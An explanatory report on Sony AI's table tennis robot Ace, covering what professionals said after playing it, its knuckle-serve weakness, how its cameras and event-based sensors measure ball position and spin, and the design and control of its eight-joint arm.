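Stone told Sony AI that Ace had caught up with people in power and spin by December 2025. The June figures support him on speed. He may also be right about spin when Ace is compared with elite players, but the best professionals still produced more spin than Ace could.

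## What players said about facing Ace

Opponents can often explain what made a shot hard to deal with, which speed and spin measurements don't show. The most detailed public comments on Ace come from four people. Mayuka Taira and Miu Hirano are professionals who lost to it. Rui Takenaka is an elite player who has both beaten and lost to it. Kinjiro Nakamura, who played at the 1992 Barcelona Olympics, commented on a shot he watched.

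All of these comments reached the public through Sony. Sony AI published Hirano's on its site and supplied Taira's and Takenaka's to Reuters, as Dunham notes. Nakamura's appear in the Nature study, which Sony's researchers wrote. The players were guests on Sony's court, and Sony AI gave each of them an award afterwards. Guests tend to be polite, and someone who has just lost has a reason to call the winner strong. Still, Sony AI also released Takenaka's explanation of how to beat the robot.

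Sony AI's project page doesn't quote most of the players who did best against Ace. These include Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, who beat Ace in April 2025, and Kazuhiro Yoshimura, who probably beat it that December, though the page profiles all three. It also doesn't quote Yamato Kawamata, who has played Ace since late 2023 and may know how it plays better than any other opponent.

Sony AI asked Hirano to describe what the 2026 matches were like because she had once ranked higher than any of the other players. That is a reasonable way to choose, but Hirano lost every game, and Ono, who won every game, could have said more about Ace's weaknesses.

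Google DeepMind gathered a broader set of reactions when it tested a less capable robot against 29 people in 2024. According to Popular Science's *Watch Google’s ping pong robot beat humans at their own game*, participants found the matches "fun" and "engaging" whether or not they won, and most wanted a rematch. Those answers also came through the robot's makers, but they included winners and losers and give a better picture of how players in general felt than quotes from four individuals can.

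### The simple serve that beat Ace

Takenaka thought the key to beating Ace was the knuckle serve, which has little or no spin. When Takenaka served with complex spin, Ace's return also had complex spin and was hard to handle. Ace's return of a knuckle serve was simpler, and Takenaka could attack it with the next shot.

Knuckle serves usually work by deception, but they shouldn't fool Ace because it measures the ball's position and spin. Takenaka didn't claim to have fooled it. Ace got the serve back, but the return was easy to attack.

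A likely reason is that a ball without spin gives the receiver none to send back, so all the spin on the return has to come from the racket brushing the ball. In April 2025, Ace produced less spin than people did. Earlier versions of Ace also had trouble with slow balls that carried little spin, which fits this explanation because a slow ball also gives the robot little speed to redirect.

If this explanation is right, the stronger motors that Sony AI fitted before the 2026 matches should have reduced the weakness. Dunham doesn't say when Takenaka won, but Takenaka first played Ace before December 2025, so the account may describe Ace before it got the new motors. Sony AI could check by comparing how often servers won the point with their third shot after knuckle serves and after spinning serves, both with the old motors and with the new ones.

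Nature Asia reports that Ace won points with many kinds of spin. Takenaka's account also suggests that some of this variety may have come from spin that opponents had put on the ball. If so, a player could make Ace less dangerous by hitting plainer shots. That would be hard to keep up in a fast rally, but a server can choose a plain serve every time.

### Why Hirano ranked Ace higher among women

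Hirano thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women but only around 50th among men. She said it makes no mistakes in a steady rally, so a woman who can't hit through its defence will struggle. She thought men could hit through it, especially those with a better serve or more power.

Her reasoning fits the other evidence fairly well. In April 2025, people scored against Ace mostly with fast topspin, as SlashGear reports, and in 2026 Ace did much worse against men than against women. However, Ace's results don't show whether the men won through power, serves or something else. The men who beat it would know, but Sony AI's account of the 2026 matches doesn't include their views.

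The rankings are more doubtful. Hirano was once fifth in the world and knows how the top women play, but she based her estimate on two matches. The highest-ranked woman in the 2026 matches was 26th at the time, so "top ten" is a forecast about players Ace hadn't faced. Hirano probably had even less evidence for her estimate for men, since women and men play singles separately.

Hirano also asked, "Is there really anyone who can beat this?" Ono had beaten Ace three times almost seven weeks earlier, though Hirano may not have known that. Her estimate that Ace would rank 50th among men also implies that dozens of people could beat it. Her question is better evidence of how it felt to play Ace than of how good Ace is.

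Despite her remark about mistakes, Hirano won 19 of the 63 points she played against Ace, either because she hit shots it couldn't return or because it missed outside the steady rallies she had in mind. The technology site Techlicious goes further than Hirano and describes Ace as winning by wearing opponents down. None of the quoted players says this. Hirano comes closest, but she and Taira both emphasize Ace's unpredictability at least as much.

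### Stopping before the shot

Part of that unpredictability comes from how Ace moves. Hirano said that wherever she hit the ball, Ace already seemed to be waiting there. It moved quickly and stopped before hitting. She said that few strong players hit while still moving, and that stronger players look less busy.

Stopping before hitting the ball hides the direction of the shot. A player who is still running has fewer shots available, and their movement often shows which one is coming. A player who has stopped can hit left or right from almost the same position, so the opponent has to wait until the racket meets the ball to see where the shot is going.

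Sony AI also built variety into the choice of shot. In the 2026 matches, Ace sampled from nine options during play, each combining a direction (left, middle or right) with topspin, backspin or no specified spin. People tend to have favourite shots that a regular opponent can learn, but sampling makes such habits harder to find. Hirano was probably right that Ace's movement didn't reveal which shot was coming, but she may also have been looking for a pattern that didn't exist.

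Taira called Ace "very hard to predict" after her December 2025 match. She and Hirano made the same complaint after playing different versions of the robot four months apart. Their agreement is better evidence than either comment alone, though Sony AI selected both comments.

### An opponent with no reactions to read

Taira said that Ace shows no emotion, so she couldn't sense which shots it disliked or struggled with. Competitive players rely on an opponent's body language, hesitation and small adjustments before a difficult return, according to Boing Boing's *Sony's table tennis robot beat a pro player she couldn't read*. Ace has no face, and its cameras stand around the court, so opponents can't follow its gaze either.

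A player can still learn from who wins each point, but only slowly. Suppose a player who wins half the points against Ace finds a serve that wins 60% of the points they start with it. If they used it every time they served, about ten times in a close game, they would win only about one extra point per game, which is too few to stand out. Yet this would raise their share of all points to 55% and their chance of winning a game from 50% to about 68%. A human opponent who looked uncomfortable might reveal the weakness after one or two serves.

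Hirano missed the guessing game around serves when playing Ace. Against a person, she might serve to one place, expect the opponent to wait there for the next serve, and then serve long. This works because people can't easily recover from a wrong guess, but Ace reacts fast enough to wait to see where the ball is going.

She also couldn't put pressure on Ace through the score. When she leads against a person, she attacks more to discourage them further. When she is behind, she keeps to her usual game and hopes the opponent will get flustered by being close to winning. Ace, she said, "just resets" after a mistake, but its opponent can still lose heart.

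In theory, having no nerves should help Ace most at 10-10, when a person may be too nervous to play an ambitious shot. The 2026 scores don't show such an advantage. Four games came down to a golden point, two against Shiomi and two against Igarashi, and Ace won two of them. It won only four of the ten games that ended with a margin of one or two points. These samples are far too small to rule out a benefit, but it can't have been large enough to decide most close games. Professionals, who have played many tense games, also may not get nervous enough for it to matter much.

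Someone who plays Ace every week would presumably stop looking for reactions and start tracking which shots work. Takenaka, who found a useful serve, had played Ace before the December tournament. This suggests that Taira's problem has a solution, though one player isn't enough to prove that experience helps.

### The shot Nakamura thought impossible

Nakamura commented on a single shot, in which Ace hit the ball soon after it bounced and put backspin on it. According to O'Brien, Nakamura told the researchers that "no one else would have been able to do that" and that he hadn't thought it was possible.

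Early hits need very precise timing because the ball is still rising. If the ball leaves the table with an upward speed of 3 metres per second and the racket arrives 10 milliseconds late, the ball is about 3 centimetres higher than expected. At the top of the bounce, where the ball is briefly neither rising nor falling, the same delay changes its height by only about half a millimetre. To produce backspin, the racket also has to brush underneath the ball at the right angle, so a height error of 3 centimetres can easily ruin the shot.

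Ace's engineers don't particularly like its habit of hitting early, but in this case the habit produced a shot that an Olympian had thought impossible. A program that learned only by copying people would have been less likely to find that shot, because it would have had few or no examples to copy.

But Nakamura also said that now that Ace had played the shot, there was "a possibility that a human could do it too". Ace showed that the shot is physically possible with a ball and racket, but not that human reactions are fast enough for it. Ace can correct its swing after the bounce, when a person has almost no time to do so. A player would have to predict the bounce and commit to the stroke in advance. That might work against a familiar shot, when the player can guess the spin, but it would be much riskier against an opponent who varies their shots.

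Nakamura was judging only one shot, so his surprise doesn't show much about how often Ace does something new. He also may not have been a neutral observer, because Sony AI says past Olympians helped with its evaluation and match design, though it doesn't name them.

### Practising against Ace

Hirano also thought players could learn from Ace. She said existing table tennis machines are so far from human level that she had never seen adult players use them. She considered Ace good enough for even top players to practise with, and thought some would want to use it if their training centre had one.

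An ordinary practice machine fires balls at a chosen speed and spin, which is useful for repeating a stroke, but it doesn't return the player's shot. Ace can return shots, so a player can use it to practise rallies. The 2026 network also takes the desired direction and type of spin as input, so a coach could presumably ask for backspin to the left again and again while the player works on that return. A human partner would get tired and would find it hard to hit every ball the same way.

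One possible use Sony AI lists for the technology is "adaptive training", which would mean adjusting practice to each player. Ace has the physical skill for this, but somebody would still have to decide what each player needs, and a coach might choose better exercises than the robot.

Players practising against Ace also couldn't work on reading an opponent's body or handling someone who is getting nervous, skills that Hirano and Taira found useless against it. They couldn't fully prepare for the heaviest spin either, because the best professionals still produce more than Ace does. And if Ace still hits the ball unusually early, players who practised with it too much might get used to a rhythm that no human opponent has.

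There is little evidence that Ace would improve anyone's play. It is mainly Hirano's opinion after one session, and she was talking about what players would want to try. Miyu Sasaki and Kawamata have both played Ace repeatedly, so their results against other people could offer a first hint, but a proper test would need a comparison group that spent the same hours with human partners. Cost and space are also obstacles, because Ace needs a custom-built arm and a court fitted with twelve sensors. Peter Stone has compared the project to the Apollo programme, which was valuable for the technology that came out of it rather than as a product for immediate sale.

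## How Ace sees the ball and reads its spin

Miu Hirano felt that Ace was already waiting wherever she hit the ball. Ace can get there early partly because it measures the ball's position 200 times a second and its spin up to 700 times a second, according to Sony AI. Nine ordinary video cameras locate the ball. Three "gaze control systems" follow it and measure its spin from its printed logo. Each has an event-based sensor, a telephoto lens and a pair of moving mirrors.

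News reports often mention nine cameras. Jacobs, for example, also writes of "three separate vision subsystems". Sony AI counts twelve sensors. Both numbers are correct, because Sony AI's count includes the event-based sensors.

### Locating the ball

The nine cameras use Sony's IMX273 chips, which record whole frames. Software finds the ball in each frame by its colour, according to *1000 Rallies* (Kreiser, Aydin and colleagues, 2026), a Sony AI study of event-based tracking that describes the steps for a similar set of cameras. The software keeps the orange pixels, discards those that haven't changed since an earlier frame, and fits a circle around each remaining patch. It counts a patch as the ball if it is round and about the right size. This method is fast but works only with a ball of the expected colour.

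The ball's position in one camera's image gives its direction but not its distance, so the ball could be anywhere along a straight line, or ray, that starts at the camera. A second camera in a different place gives another ray, and the ball is where the two cross. This method, called triangulation, requires knowing exactly where each camera is and which way it points.

For example, suppose two cameras are four metres apart, and from each one the ball appears at 45 degrees to the line between them. The ball must then be two metres from that line, opposite its midpoint.

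Real measurements contain small errors, so the rays usually pass close to each other without meeting. The normal solution is to pick the point that fits all the rays best, as Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do for two cameras in *Biologically Inspired Event-Based Perception*. With *n* cameras, this point minimises *d*₁² + *d*₂² + … + *d*ₙ², where each *d* is the distance from the point to one camera's ray.

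Placing the cameras far apart makes the ball's calculated position more accurate. In the example, an error of 0.1 degrees in one camera's direction moves that position by about 5 millimetres. If the cameras were only half a metre apart and the ball three metres in front of them, the rays would cross at a narrow angle and the same error would move the calculated position by about 3 centimetres. Placing nine cameras around the court avoids such narrow angles and leaves some cameras with a clear view when the player or the robot's arm blocks others.

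A shared electronic signal keeps Ace's sensors synchronized. A ball travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 centimetres in a millisecond, so two cameras that fired a millisecond apart would capture it in different places.

The result is accurate to about 3 millimetres, less than a tenth of the ball's diameter, throughout a space 14 metres long, 7 metres wide and 5 metres high. *Event-based Gaze Control System for Accurate Real-time Spin Estimation* (Hu, Schilling and colleagues, 2026), Sony AI's detailed account of how Ace measures spin, gives this figure. *Bridging the sim2real gap in the table tennis robot* (Bi, Conti and colleagues, 2026), by another Sony AI team, reports the same error for a six-camera system.

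### Why spin needs a different sensor

The position cameras take too few frames per second to measure the heaviest spin. A ball with topspin of 150 revolutions per second makes three quarters of a turn in the 5 milliseconds between frames. The second frame looks the same as if the ball had made a quarter turn the other way, which would be backspin of 50 revolutions per second. A robot that mistook this topspin for backspin would predict that the ball would float when it was about to dip.

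A camera can tell which way a ball is spinning only if the ball makes less than half a turn between frames. At 200 frames per second, the limit is 100 revolutions per second, but the fastest spins in the sport reach about 160. At 700 measurements per second, a ball spinning that fast makes less than a quarter turn between measurements, so the smallest rotation that fits the measurements is the correct one.

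This comparison understates the advantage of an event-based sensor, which doesn't take frames. Each pixel records a change in brightness as an "event" and times it to within about a microsecond, during which the ball turns about a twentieth of a degree. The figure of 700 per second is only how often the software produces a new result.

Frame cameras could also use the ball's flight to resolve the ambiguity. *Table tennis ball spin estimation with an event camera* (Gossard, Krismer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that calculates the flight path for each possible spin and keeps the spin whose path best matches the real one, but this means waiting until enough of the flight is visible. Fast spin also blurs the image. At 150 revolutions per second, a logo on the ball's equator moves at 19 metres per second relative to the ball's centre, so even an exposure of a fifth of a millisecond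 would smear it over almost 4 millimetres.

Event-based sensors blur much less, but they don't by themselves make the ball larger in the image. Kreiser and colleagues filmed the court with fixed event-based cameras that used the same IMX636 chip as Ace. At the focal length they give, a ball three metres away is about 11 pixels wide, which leaves very few pixels for the logo. The telephoto lens in Ace's gaze control system makes it about 137 pixels wide.

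### Keeping the ball in view

The close-up view is only about 1.8 degrees wide, or 9 centimetres at a distance of three metres, and a ball at 20 metres per second would cross it in less than 5 milliseconds. The gaze control system therefore has to follow the ball, so it needs the ball's position from the nine position cameras.

Two small mirrors steer the camera's view, one left and right and the other up and down. They are much lighter than a camera, so motors can turn them very quickly. Hu and colleagues calculate that the mirrors could follow an object three metres away moving sideways at 855 metres per second, over 40 times the speed of a hard shot. An electrically controlled liquid lens refocuses in about 3 milliseconds as the ball's distance changes.

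The mirrors also have to aim ahead of the ball's last measured position, because the position data are about 7.5 milliseconds old when they arrive. In that time, a ball at 20 metres per second moves 15 centimetres, far enough to leave the view. Software calculates where the ball is now, using gravity, air drag and the Magnus effect. A neural network then finds the ball in the event data, and the software corrects the aim if the ball isn't in the centre.

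When the ball bounces on the table, the software predicts its new path from its speed and spin before the bounce, so the spin measurement helps the mirrors follow the ball. A racket hit is much harder to predict, so after each hit the tracker starts again with the first few positions from the nine cameras.

Following the ball also makes its spin easier to measure. With a fixed sensor, the ball's flight across the image triggers events that can be mistaken for rotation. Hu and colleagues recorded 30 shots from a ball machine with a gaze control system and a fixed event-based camera placed next to it. With the fixed camera, the calculated spin axis was wrong by an average of 60 or 89 degrees, depending on the method, because the software mostly measured the ball's flight. Their most accurate method had an average axis error of 5.4 degrees with the gaze control system but produced no result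 with the fixed camera.

### Turning events into a spin measurement

Sony AI's most accurate method tests possible spins. As the logo moves, its edges trigger events at different places and times. The software works out where on the ball's surface each event happened. For each possible spin, it then rotates every event back to where that part of the ball would have been at a single reference time.

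If the guess is right, events from the same edge line up and form a sharp picture of the logo; otherwise they spread out. For example, if the ball makes 150 revolutions per second and the guess is 140, then after 10 milliseconds the events are 36 degrees out of place, or more than a centimetre along the ball's equator.

To measure sharpness, the software divides the ball's surface into small cells and counts the events in each. A sharp picture has a few very full cells and many empty ones, so the counts have a high variance. The method picks the spin **ω** with the highest variance:

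**ω**\* = arg max Var(*I*(**ω**))

Here *I*(**ω**) is the set of counts after rewinding by **ω**, a vector that gives both the axis and the rate of spin.

This search takes about 37 milliseconds on average, which is too slow for a match. Hu and colleagues therefore used it to label recordings of real shots and trained a neural network to give similar answers much faster. The network uses 15 milliseconds of events at a time. They had 3,969 recordings from matches and a ball machine, and set aside 1,050 for testing.

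The network also estimates its own uncertainty. If *e* is its error on one part of the spin and σ² is the variance it reports, training tries to minimise:

½(*e*²/σ² + ln σ²)

The loss heavily penalizes a small variance when the error is large, but it always penalizes a large variance somewhat too. For a given error *e*, the loss is lowest at σ² = *e*². The network therefore learns to output a larger variance when its error is likely to be larger, for instance when the logo is hard to make out.

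The network tends to underestimate heavy spin, so a graphics processor tries many spin rates around the network's chosen axis and replaces the network's rate if another gives a sharper picture. The process can produce 750 results per second with a delay of 3 milliseconds, slightly more than the "up to 700" per second that Sony AI gave in April 2026. The delay presumably doesn't include the 15 milliseconds spent collecting events, so a reliable reading just after a hit probably takes longer than 3 milliseconds.

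### How accurate the spin measurements are

Hu and colleagues first tested the slower method on balls that a motor turned at a known speed. The average error was 1.2% for the spin rate and 1.5 degrees for the axis. To test it in flight, they used a ball with a pattern of dots, so they could work out its orientation with ordinary cameras. The errors were 2.1% and 5.4 degrees, although the dots make this test easier than reading a single logo.

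Players can't use dotted balls in official matches, so there is no separate measurement of spin in match play to compare with. Hu and colleagues instead compared the fast network with the slower method and found average differences of 8.8% in spin rate and 6.4 degrees in spin axis. For a ball with 150 revolutions per second of topspin, an 8.8% error is about 13 revolutions per second. Tilting the axis by 6.4 degrees would add about 17 revolutions per second of sidespin that the ball doesn't have.

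These averages appear to cover only the half of the results the network was most confident about, so the average over all results would be worse. They also leave out any mistakes the network learned from the slower method. However, the spin changes little between hits and bounces, so Ace's software can combine up to 45 recent readings. It gives more weight to those the network is more confident about and discards outliers. The policy also learned in simulation to cope with imperfect readings.

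The network's errors grew with spin, probably because its training data included few examples of very heavy spin. These larger errors may be one reason why Sony AI reports a return rate only for spins of up to 450 radians per second.

### When the logo is hidden

If the ball's logo is near one end of the spin axis and that end faces away from a sensor, the logo stays hidden from that sensor as the ball spins. Ace has three gaze control systems because a sensor in a different position may have a clear view of the logo. The software uses whichever system's result has the lowest uncertainty.

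Hu and colleagues examined 2,642 stretches of free flight from seven elite matches. The logo was hidden for more than half the time in 2.2% of them. If it was visible earlier in the same flight, Ace can keep using those measurements. A logo that stays hidden from the start is more serious because all the readings are then uncertain, but this is rare enough that Ace probably loses few points to it. An opponent would also find it hard to exploit, since players can't control where the logo is when they hit the ball in a rally. A server could try to place it, but would still have to guess which angles the sensors cover.

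### What the latency figures mean

Ace's perception system takes 10.2 milliseconds to sense the ball and calculate its state. Choosing a command and starting to move the arm take another 10 milliseconds, so only the end-to-end delay of 20.2 milliseconds is comparable to a human reaction time.

| Delay | What it covers | Distance travelled at 20 m/s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | Calculating the spin | 6 cm | Hu and colleagues |
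| 7.5 ms | Measuring the position | 15 cm | Hu and colleagues |
| 8.5 ms | Detecting the ball, 2026 robot | 17 cm | Sony AI |
| 10.2 ms | Perception, Nature study | 20 cm | Sony AI |
| 20.2 ms | End to end, Nature study | 40 cm | Sony AI |

The 7.5 milliseconds may be lower than the other position figures because Hu and colleagues tested a different version or stopped timing at an earlier step.

Before the 2026 matches, the engineers cut the delay in detecting the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. If nothing else changed, the end-to-end delay fell to about 18.5 milliseconds. On a hard shot, the ball travels only about 3 centimetres in the time saved. The stronger motors and larger network probably mattered more, although Sony AI calls the faster detection particularly important against professionals.

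The latency figures also exclude the wait for the next frame. If an opponent hits the ball just after the cameras capture a frame, almost 5 milliseconds pass before they record its new direction.

### Other research on event-based tracking

Ace uses ordinary cameras to find the ball, even though event-based sensors are very fast. Several teams have tried event-based sensors for this task, and their results suggest that Sony AI's choice was reasonable.

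*An Event-Based Perception Pipeline for a Table Tennis Robot* (Ziegler, Gossard and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that tracks the ball with two event-based cameras mounted on a ceiling. Its software updates an image with every event and repeatedly searches it for a circle. It located the ball about 4,136 times a second, compared with 149 for a system with ordinary cameras, with nearly the same error (1.34 pixels versus 1.32). The more frequent updates also helped it predict the ball's flight. But in these tests a machine launched the balls at about 4 metres per second and nothing else was moving, and the team hadn't yet connected the system to a robot.

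A real match is harder because the players' movements also trigger events. When Kreiser and colleagues tried the same method on recordings of competitive rallies, it found the ball in only 36% of flights. Wang and colleagues also concluded that the method works only when the ball is alone in view.

Wang and colleagues tried to solve this by looking for the pattern of events that a flying ball produces. Their software removes isolated events and groups the rest into clusters. It keeps events where a pixel became brighter, which mostly come from the ball's front edge, and checks whether they form a circle. With people moving in view, the error was 2.6 to 2.9 pixels. The software almost never mistook something else for the ball, but in the hardest scene it missed the ball about a fifth of the time.

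Their method cut latency by up to 96.4% compared with ordinary images, but it may not be faster than Ace. The comparison was with a neural network running on a laptop processor, which is much slower than Ace's search for an orange patch on dedicated hardware. They also tested their robot only in simulation.

*Egocentric Event-Based Vision for Ping Pong Ball Trajectory Prediction* (Alberico, Cannici et al., 2025) describes a different way to reduce the amount of data. The researchers mounted the camera on a pair of glasses and processed only the events near where the wearer was looking, with a total delay of at most 4.5 milliseconds. This shows how fast event-based tracking can be, but a robot has no human gaze to guide it.

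Kreiser and colleagues connected event-based tracking to a real robot. They trained a neural network that estimates the ball's position and speed 400 times a second from three cameras. An industrial arm using this system returned all 35 balls from a machine and 75% of balls in rallies with people. These results aren't comparable to Ace's return rate because the robot and the opponents were different.

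The delay was up to 12.5 milliseconds, including up to 6 for transferring data from the cameras, so the event-based system was no faster than Ace's ordinary cameras. It was also less accurate, with an error of about 8 millimetres. Its predictions of where the ball would bounce were off by 7.7 centimetres, compared with 1.8 centimetres using the ordinary cameras. The comparison favours the ordinary cameras, since there were up to 14 of them and their measurements were also used as the correct answers. Even so, it gives little reason to think that Ace would track the ball better with event-based sensors alone.

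Only some of this evidence is independent of Sony. Kreiser and colleagues work for Sony AI, and Sony AI partly funded the study by Ziegler and colleagues. Wang and colleagues list no Sony funding. Their results support the claim that event-based sensors can follow a fast ball with little data and little delay, but they didn't measure spin, which is what Ace uses these sensors for.

The closest outside work on spin is by Gossard and colleagues at the University of Tübingen, whom Sony AI also funded. They tested one fixed event-based camera on 20 balls from a machine. Their average errors were 10.7 revolutions per second for the spin rate and 32.9 degrees for the axis, slightly worse than those of a method that used an ordinary camera. This suggests Ace's mirrors and telephoto lens matter at least as much as the event-based sensor.

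The evidence for the accuracy of Ace's spin measurements therefore comes from Sony AI's own tests. Another laboratory could check the measurements fairly easily. Hu and colleagues say that every part except two 3D-printed mounts can be bought, and they plan to publish their recordings and a parts list.

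## The eight-joint arm and how it is controlled

Once its cameras have located the ball, Ace has to get a racket there at the right moment, angle and speed. Sony AI built its own arm for this. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026), Sony AI's account of the machine, says that no industrial robot on sale had the acceleration, speed and reach to compete with professionals.

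To work out what the arm needed, the engineers used motion capture to record two players with university league experience. They used the racket paths to choose a working area 3.6 metres square that includes half the table and extends from 30 centimetres below the tabletop to 90 centimetres above it. They also timed two players from a Japanese professional league. In match rallies, each player hit the ball every 1.01 seconds on average, and the shortest time between a player's hits was 0.67 seconds.

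The engineers wanted Ace to make a full swing every 0.8 seconds, with the racket reaching 20 metres per second, as it does in an elite player's smash. The finished arm reached 22 metres per second at that swing rate. In the quickest exchanges it presumably has to use a shorter swing.

The racket weighs about 180 grams, but at 20 metres per second the air resistance on it can reach 5.8 newtons, more than three times its weight. In earlier tests, air resistance made an industrial robot run out of torque (turning force) and stop with an alarm.

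### Why the arm has eight joints

Two sliding joints move the base of the arm forwards and backwards and from side to side. The base has an overhang, so the arm's first rotating joint can move out above the table. This lets the racket reach the net without longer, heavier links.

Three of the six rotating joints turn about parallel axes, so their speeds add up. Suppose the arm is straight, these joints are 1, 0.6 and 0.3 metres from the racket, and each turns at 10 radians per second. The racket then moves at 10 + 6 + 3 = 19 metres per second. Two joints nearer the base turn the plane of this swing, and the last joint adjusts the angle of the racket.

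Peter Dürr told Dunham that a robot needs at least eight joints to play at this level. Three set the racket's position, two set its orientation, and three give the shot its speed and power. Orientation needs only two because rotating the racket in the plane of its face doesn't affect the ball.

It is less obvious why the arm needs another three joints, since the joints that place the racket also move it. The racket's velocity is **v** = *J*(**q**)**q̇**, where **q** is the list of joint positions and **q̇** is the list of joint speeds. The matrix *J* shows how the racket moves when each joint moves slightly, and it depends on the arm's posture. For example, a fully stretched arm can swing its racket sideways quickly but can't push it any further away.

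With five joints, an arm can put the racket in a given place at a given angle in only a few postures, and it may not be able to swing fast in the direction the shot needs from any of them. Eight joints give Ace a continuous range of postures, so it can choose one that lets it move the racket fast in the right direction, or one that keeps the arm clear of the table.

A robot arm can hit the ball well with fewer than eight joints. In *High Speed Robotic Table Tennis Swinging Using Lightweight Hardware*, Nguyen, Cancio and Kim (2025) produced a variety of strokes and spins with a five-joint arm. But that arm hit balls along a fixed plane, according to Sony AI's *Ace! Motion Planning of Professional-Level Table Tennis Serves with a Robot Arm* (Torrente, Maeda and colleagues, 2026). Ace has to meet the ball almost anywhere around its half of the table.

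The arm is symmetrical, so it has no separate forehand and backhand. Between rallies, the racket points away from the table, which gives the arm plenty of room to accelerate when it swings to either side.

For serves, a feeder in a corner of the court puts a ball in the cup on the racket's handle. The arm keeps the racket level until the toss so that the ball doesn't fall out. International rules let the referee allow one-handed serves for players who can't use both hands because of a disability, and Sony AI applied this exception to Ace.

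Sony AI's Zurich office is too small for the full machine, so the engineers there use a version with one sliding joint and one extra rotating joint in the base. This version can swing the racket faster, but the same motion often needs more torque. Ace used the full machine, which has two sliding joints, in its matches against professionals in Tokyo.

### A light arm that doesn't bend

A heavy arm needs strong motors, which add more weight. But an arm that is too thin bends and vibrates, so the racket is slightly off the position calculated from the joints. Sony AI says that stiffness, low vibration and precise motors make Ace respond consistently to commands. The policy depends on this consistency because it learned to play with a simulated arm.

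The engineers saved weight with topology optimization, in which software removes material that contributes little to a part's stiffness. They first calculated the forces on each part in the arm's most demanding postures, at the highest joint speeds and accelerations, and marked the surfaces that could not change, such as those where parts join. The software then searched for the lightest shape whose natural frequencies, the rates at which it tends to vibrate, stayed above a set limit.

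For a simple weight on a spring, the natural frequency is

*f* = (1/2π)√(*k*/*m*)

where *k* is the stiffness and *m* the mass. Removing 30% of the mass without losing stiffness would raise the frequency by about 20%. Removing material that carries a lot of load would reduce *k* and lower the frequency, so the limit on frequency protects that material.

The results look more like bones than machine parts and are hard to make with ordinary tools. The engineers adapted the shapes for 3D printing, checked their strength and resistance to fatigue, and printed the links in a light metal alloy. The four parts they optimized lost almost a third of their combined mass:

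| Part | Mass before | Mass after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link 4 | 0.84 kg | 0.60 kg | 29% |
| Link 3 | 2.27 kg | 1.70 kg | 25% |
| Overhanging base arm | 6.16 kg | 4.30 kg | 30% |
| Pedestal | 6.23 kg | 4.00 kg | 36% |
| Total | 15.50 kg | 10.60 kg | 32% |

The two links lost much less mass than the base parts, but each gram saved on the links matters more because the rotating joints swing them at high speed.

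To make the arm's motion predictable, the engineers also built a mathematical model of how each joint responds to commands. They wanted the model to predict the racket's position to within 4 millimetres and its angle to within 0.003 radians, or about 0.17 degrees. They chose the angle target by calculating how far a small change in the ball's direction would move its landing point. If the ball is hit from two metres behind the net, a change of 0.003 radians moves the landing point by about 10 centimetres at the far end of the table. The angle target may be slightly too lenient, because tilting a racket can change the ball's direction by up to about twice the tilt.

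In a test on 62 seconds of strokes from a session against a real player, the model did much better than the target. Its joint errors corresponded to average errors of about 0.6 millimetres and 0.0009 radians at the racket. But the engineers compared the model's predictions with the measured joint positions, so the test wouldn't have revealed any bending in the links. Torrente and colleagues list such bending among the possible reasons some serves that worked in simulation failed on the real robot.

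### From the policy to the motors

Sony AI says that Ace's policy runs on a 1 kHz control cycle, or 1,000 steps per second. But *Sony AI's 'Ace' Robot Beats Elite Players in Table Tennis Tests*, a news digest from Particle.news, reports that the policy updates its decisions about every 32 milliseconds, or roughly 31 times per second.

These figures most likely describe different steps. Mukai and colleagues write that the control computer sends each motor's amplifier a new target position every millisecond, which accounts for the 1 kHz figure. The slower rate fits the account of Walia (2026), an engineering lecturer at Nottingham Trent University, who writes in *Table tennis robot defeats some of world's best players* that Ace recalculates its trajectories "every few tens of milliseconds".

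The policy probably uses the latest measurements to choose a movement about every 32 milliseconds. A planner turns this choice into a smooth path, and the control computer sends the motors about 32 positions along it before the next decision. A racket moving at 20 metres per second travels 64 centimetres between decisions but only 2 centimetres between target positions, so the motors never have to make a large jump.

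A smooth path also has to limit jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020), a study of other robots, notes that unlimited jerk shortens the life of a robot's joints and sets off vibrations. In that study, a policy chooses the acceleration at the end of each interval, and software changes the acceleration steadily from one value to the next. If it goes from *a*₀ to *a*₁ over a time *T*, the jerk is *j* = (*a*₁ − *a*₀)/*T*, and the joint's position after a time *t* is

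*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ + *v*₀*t* + ½*a*₀*t*² + ⅙*jt*³

where *x*₀ and *v*₀ are its position and speed at the start. A computer can use this formula to calculate a target position for every millisecond.

Ace's serve planner uses the same kind of curve. It divides a swing into 32 stretches of constant jerk and minimizes the sum of the squared jerks. The swing must bring the racket within 5 millimetres of the planned contact point, with an angle error of at most half a degree and a speed error of about 1%, and then bring the arm to rest. Finding such a swing usually takes 10 to 20 milliseconds. The robot can plan a serve in advance, but in a rally only 10 milliseconds pass between perception and motion, so the rally planner must work differently or solve a simpler problem.

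*从打球机器人看Physical AI路线之争* (2026), an analysis on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, points out that the label "model-free" refers only to how Ace's policy learned, and that the robot still relies on constrained optimization, a search for the best motion within fixed limits.

The time between decisions also affects how quickly Ace reacts. If the policy decides every 32 milliseconds, a new measurement waits an average of 16 milliseconds for the next decision. Ace's end-to-end latency of 20.2 milliseconds seems to exclude this wait, since perception and motion already account for the full 20.2. With the wait included, Ace would respond to an unexpected change after about 36 milliseconds on average and 52 at worst, still much faster than an elite player's 230.

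The arm also lags slightly behind its commands. At top speed the racket was up to 12.8 centimetres behind its target, a delay of just under 6 milliseconds. This would ruin most shots if the policy didn't account for it, but the engineers included the delay in the simulated arm, so the policy learned to send its commands early enough.

### Keeping players safe

A 180-gram racket moving at 22 metres per second has about 44 joules of kinetic energy, about 80 times as much as a ball at 20 metres per second. The moving arm adds much more, so it was sensible for the early players to wear helmets, pads and glasses. Michael Spranger didn't say who issued the safety certification that later let players play without some of this gear, or what standard the robot had to meet.

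Sony AI also changed some rules for safety. For example, players may not enter the robot's side of the court, and they don't change ends during a match. Mukai and colleagues write that Ace otherwise complies with international rules, so Sony AI's statement that matches followed "official rules" is not quite accurate. These two changes probably have little effect on the score, though a player can't step around the net to reach a ball that curves back towards Ace's side.

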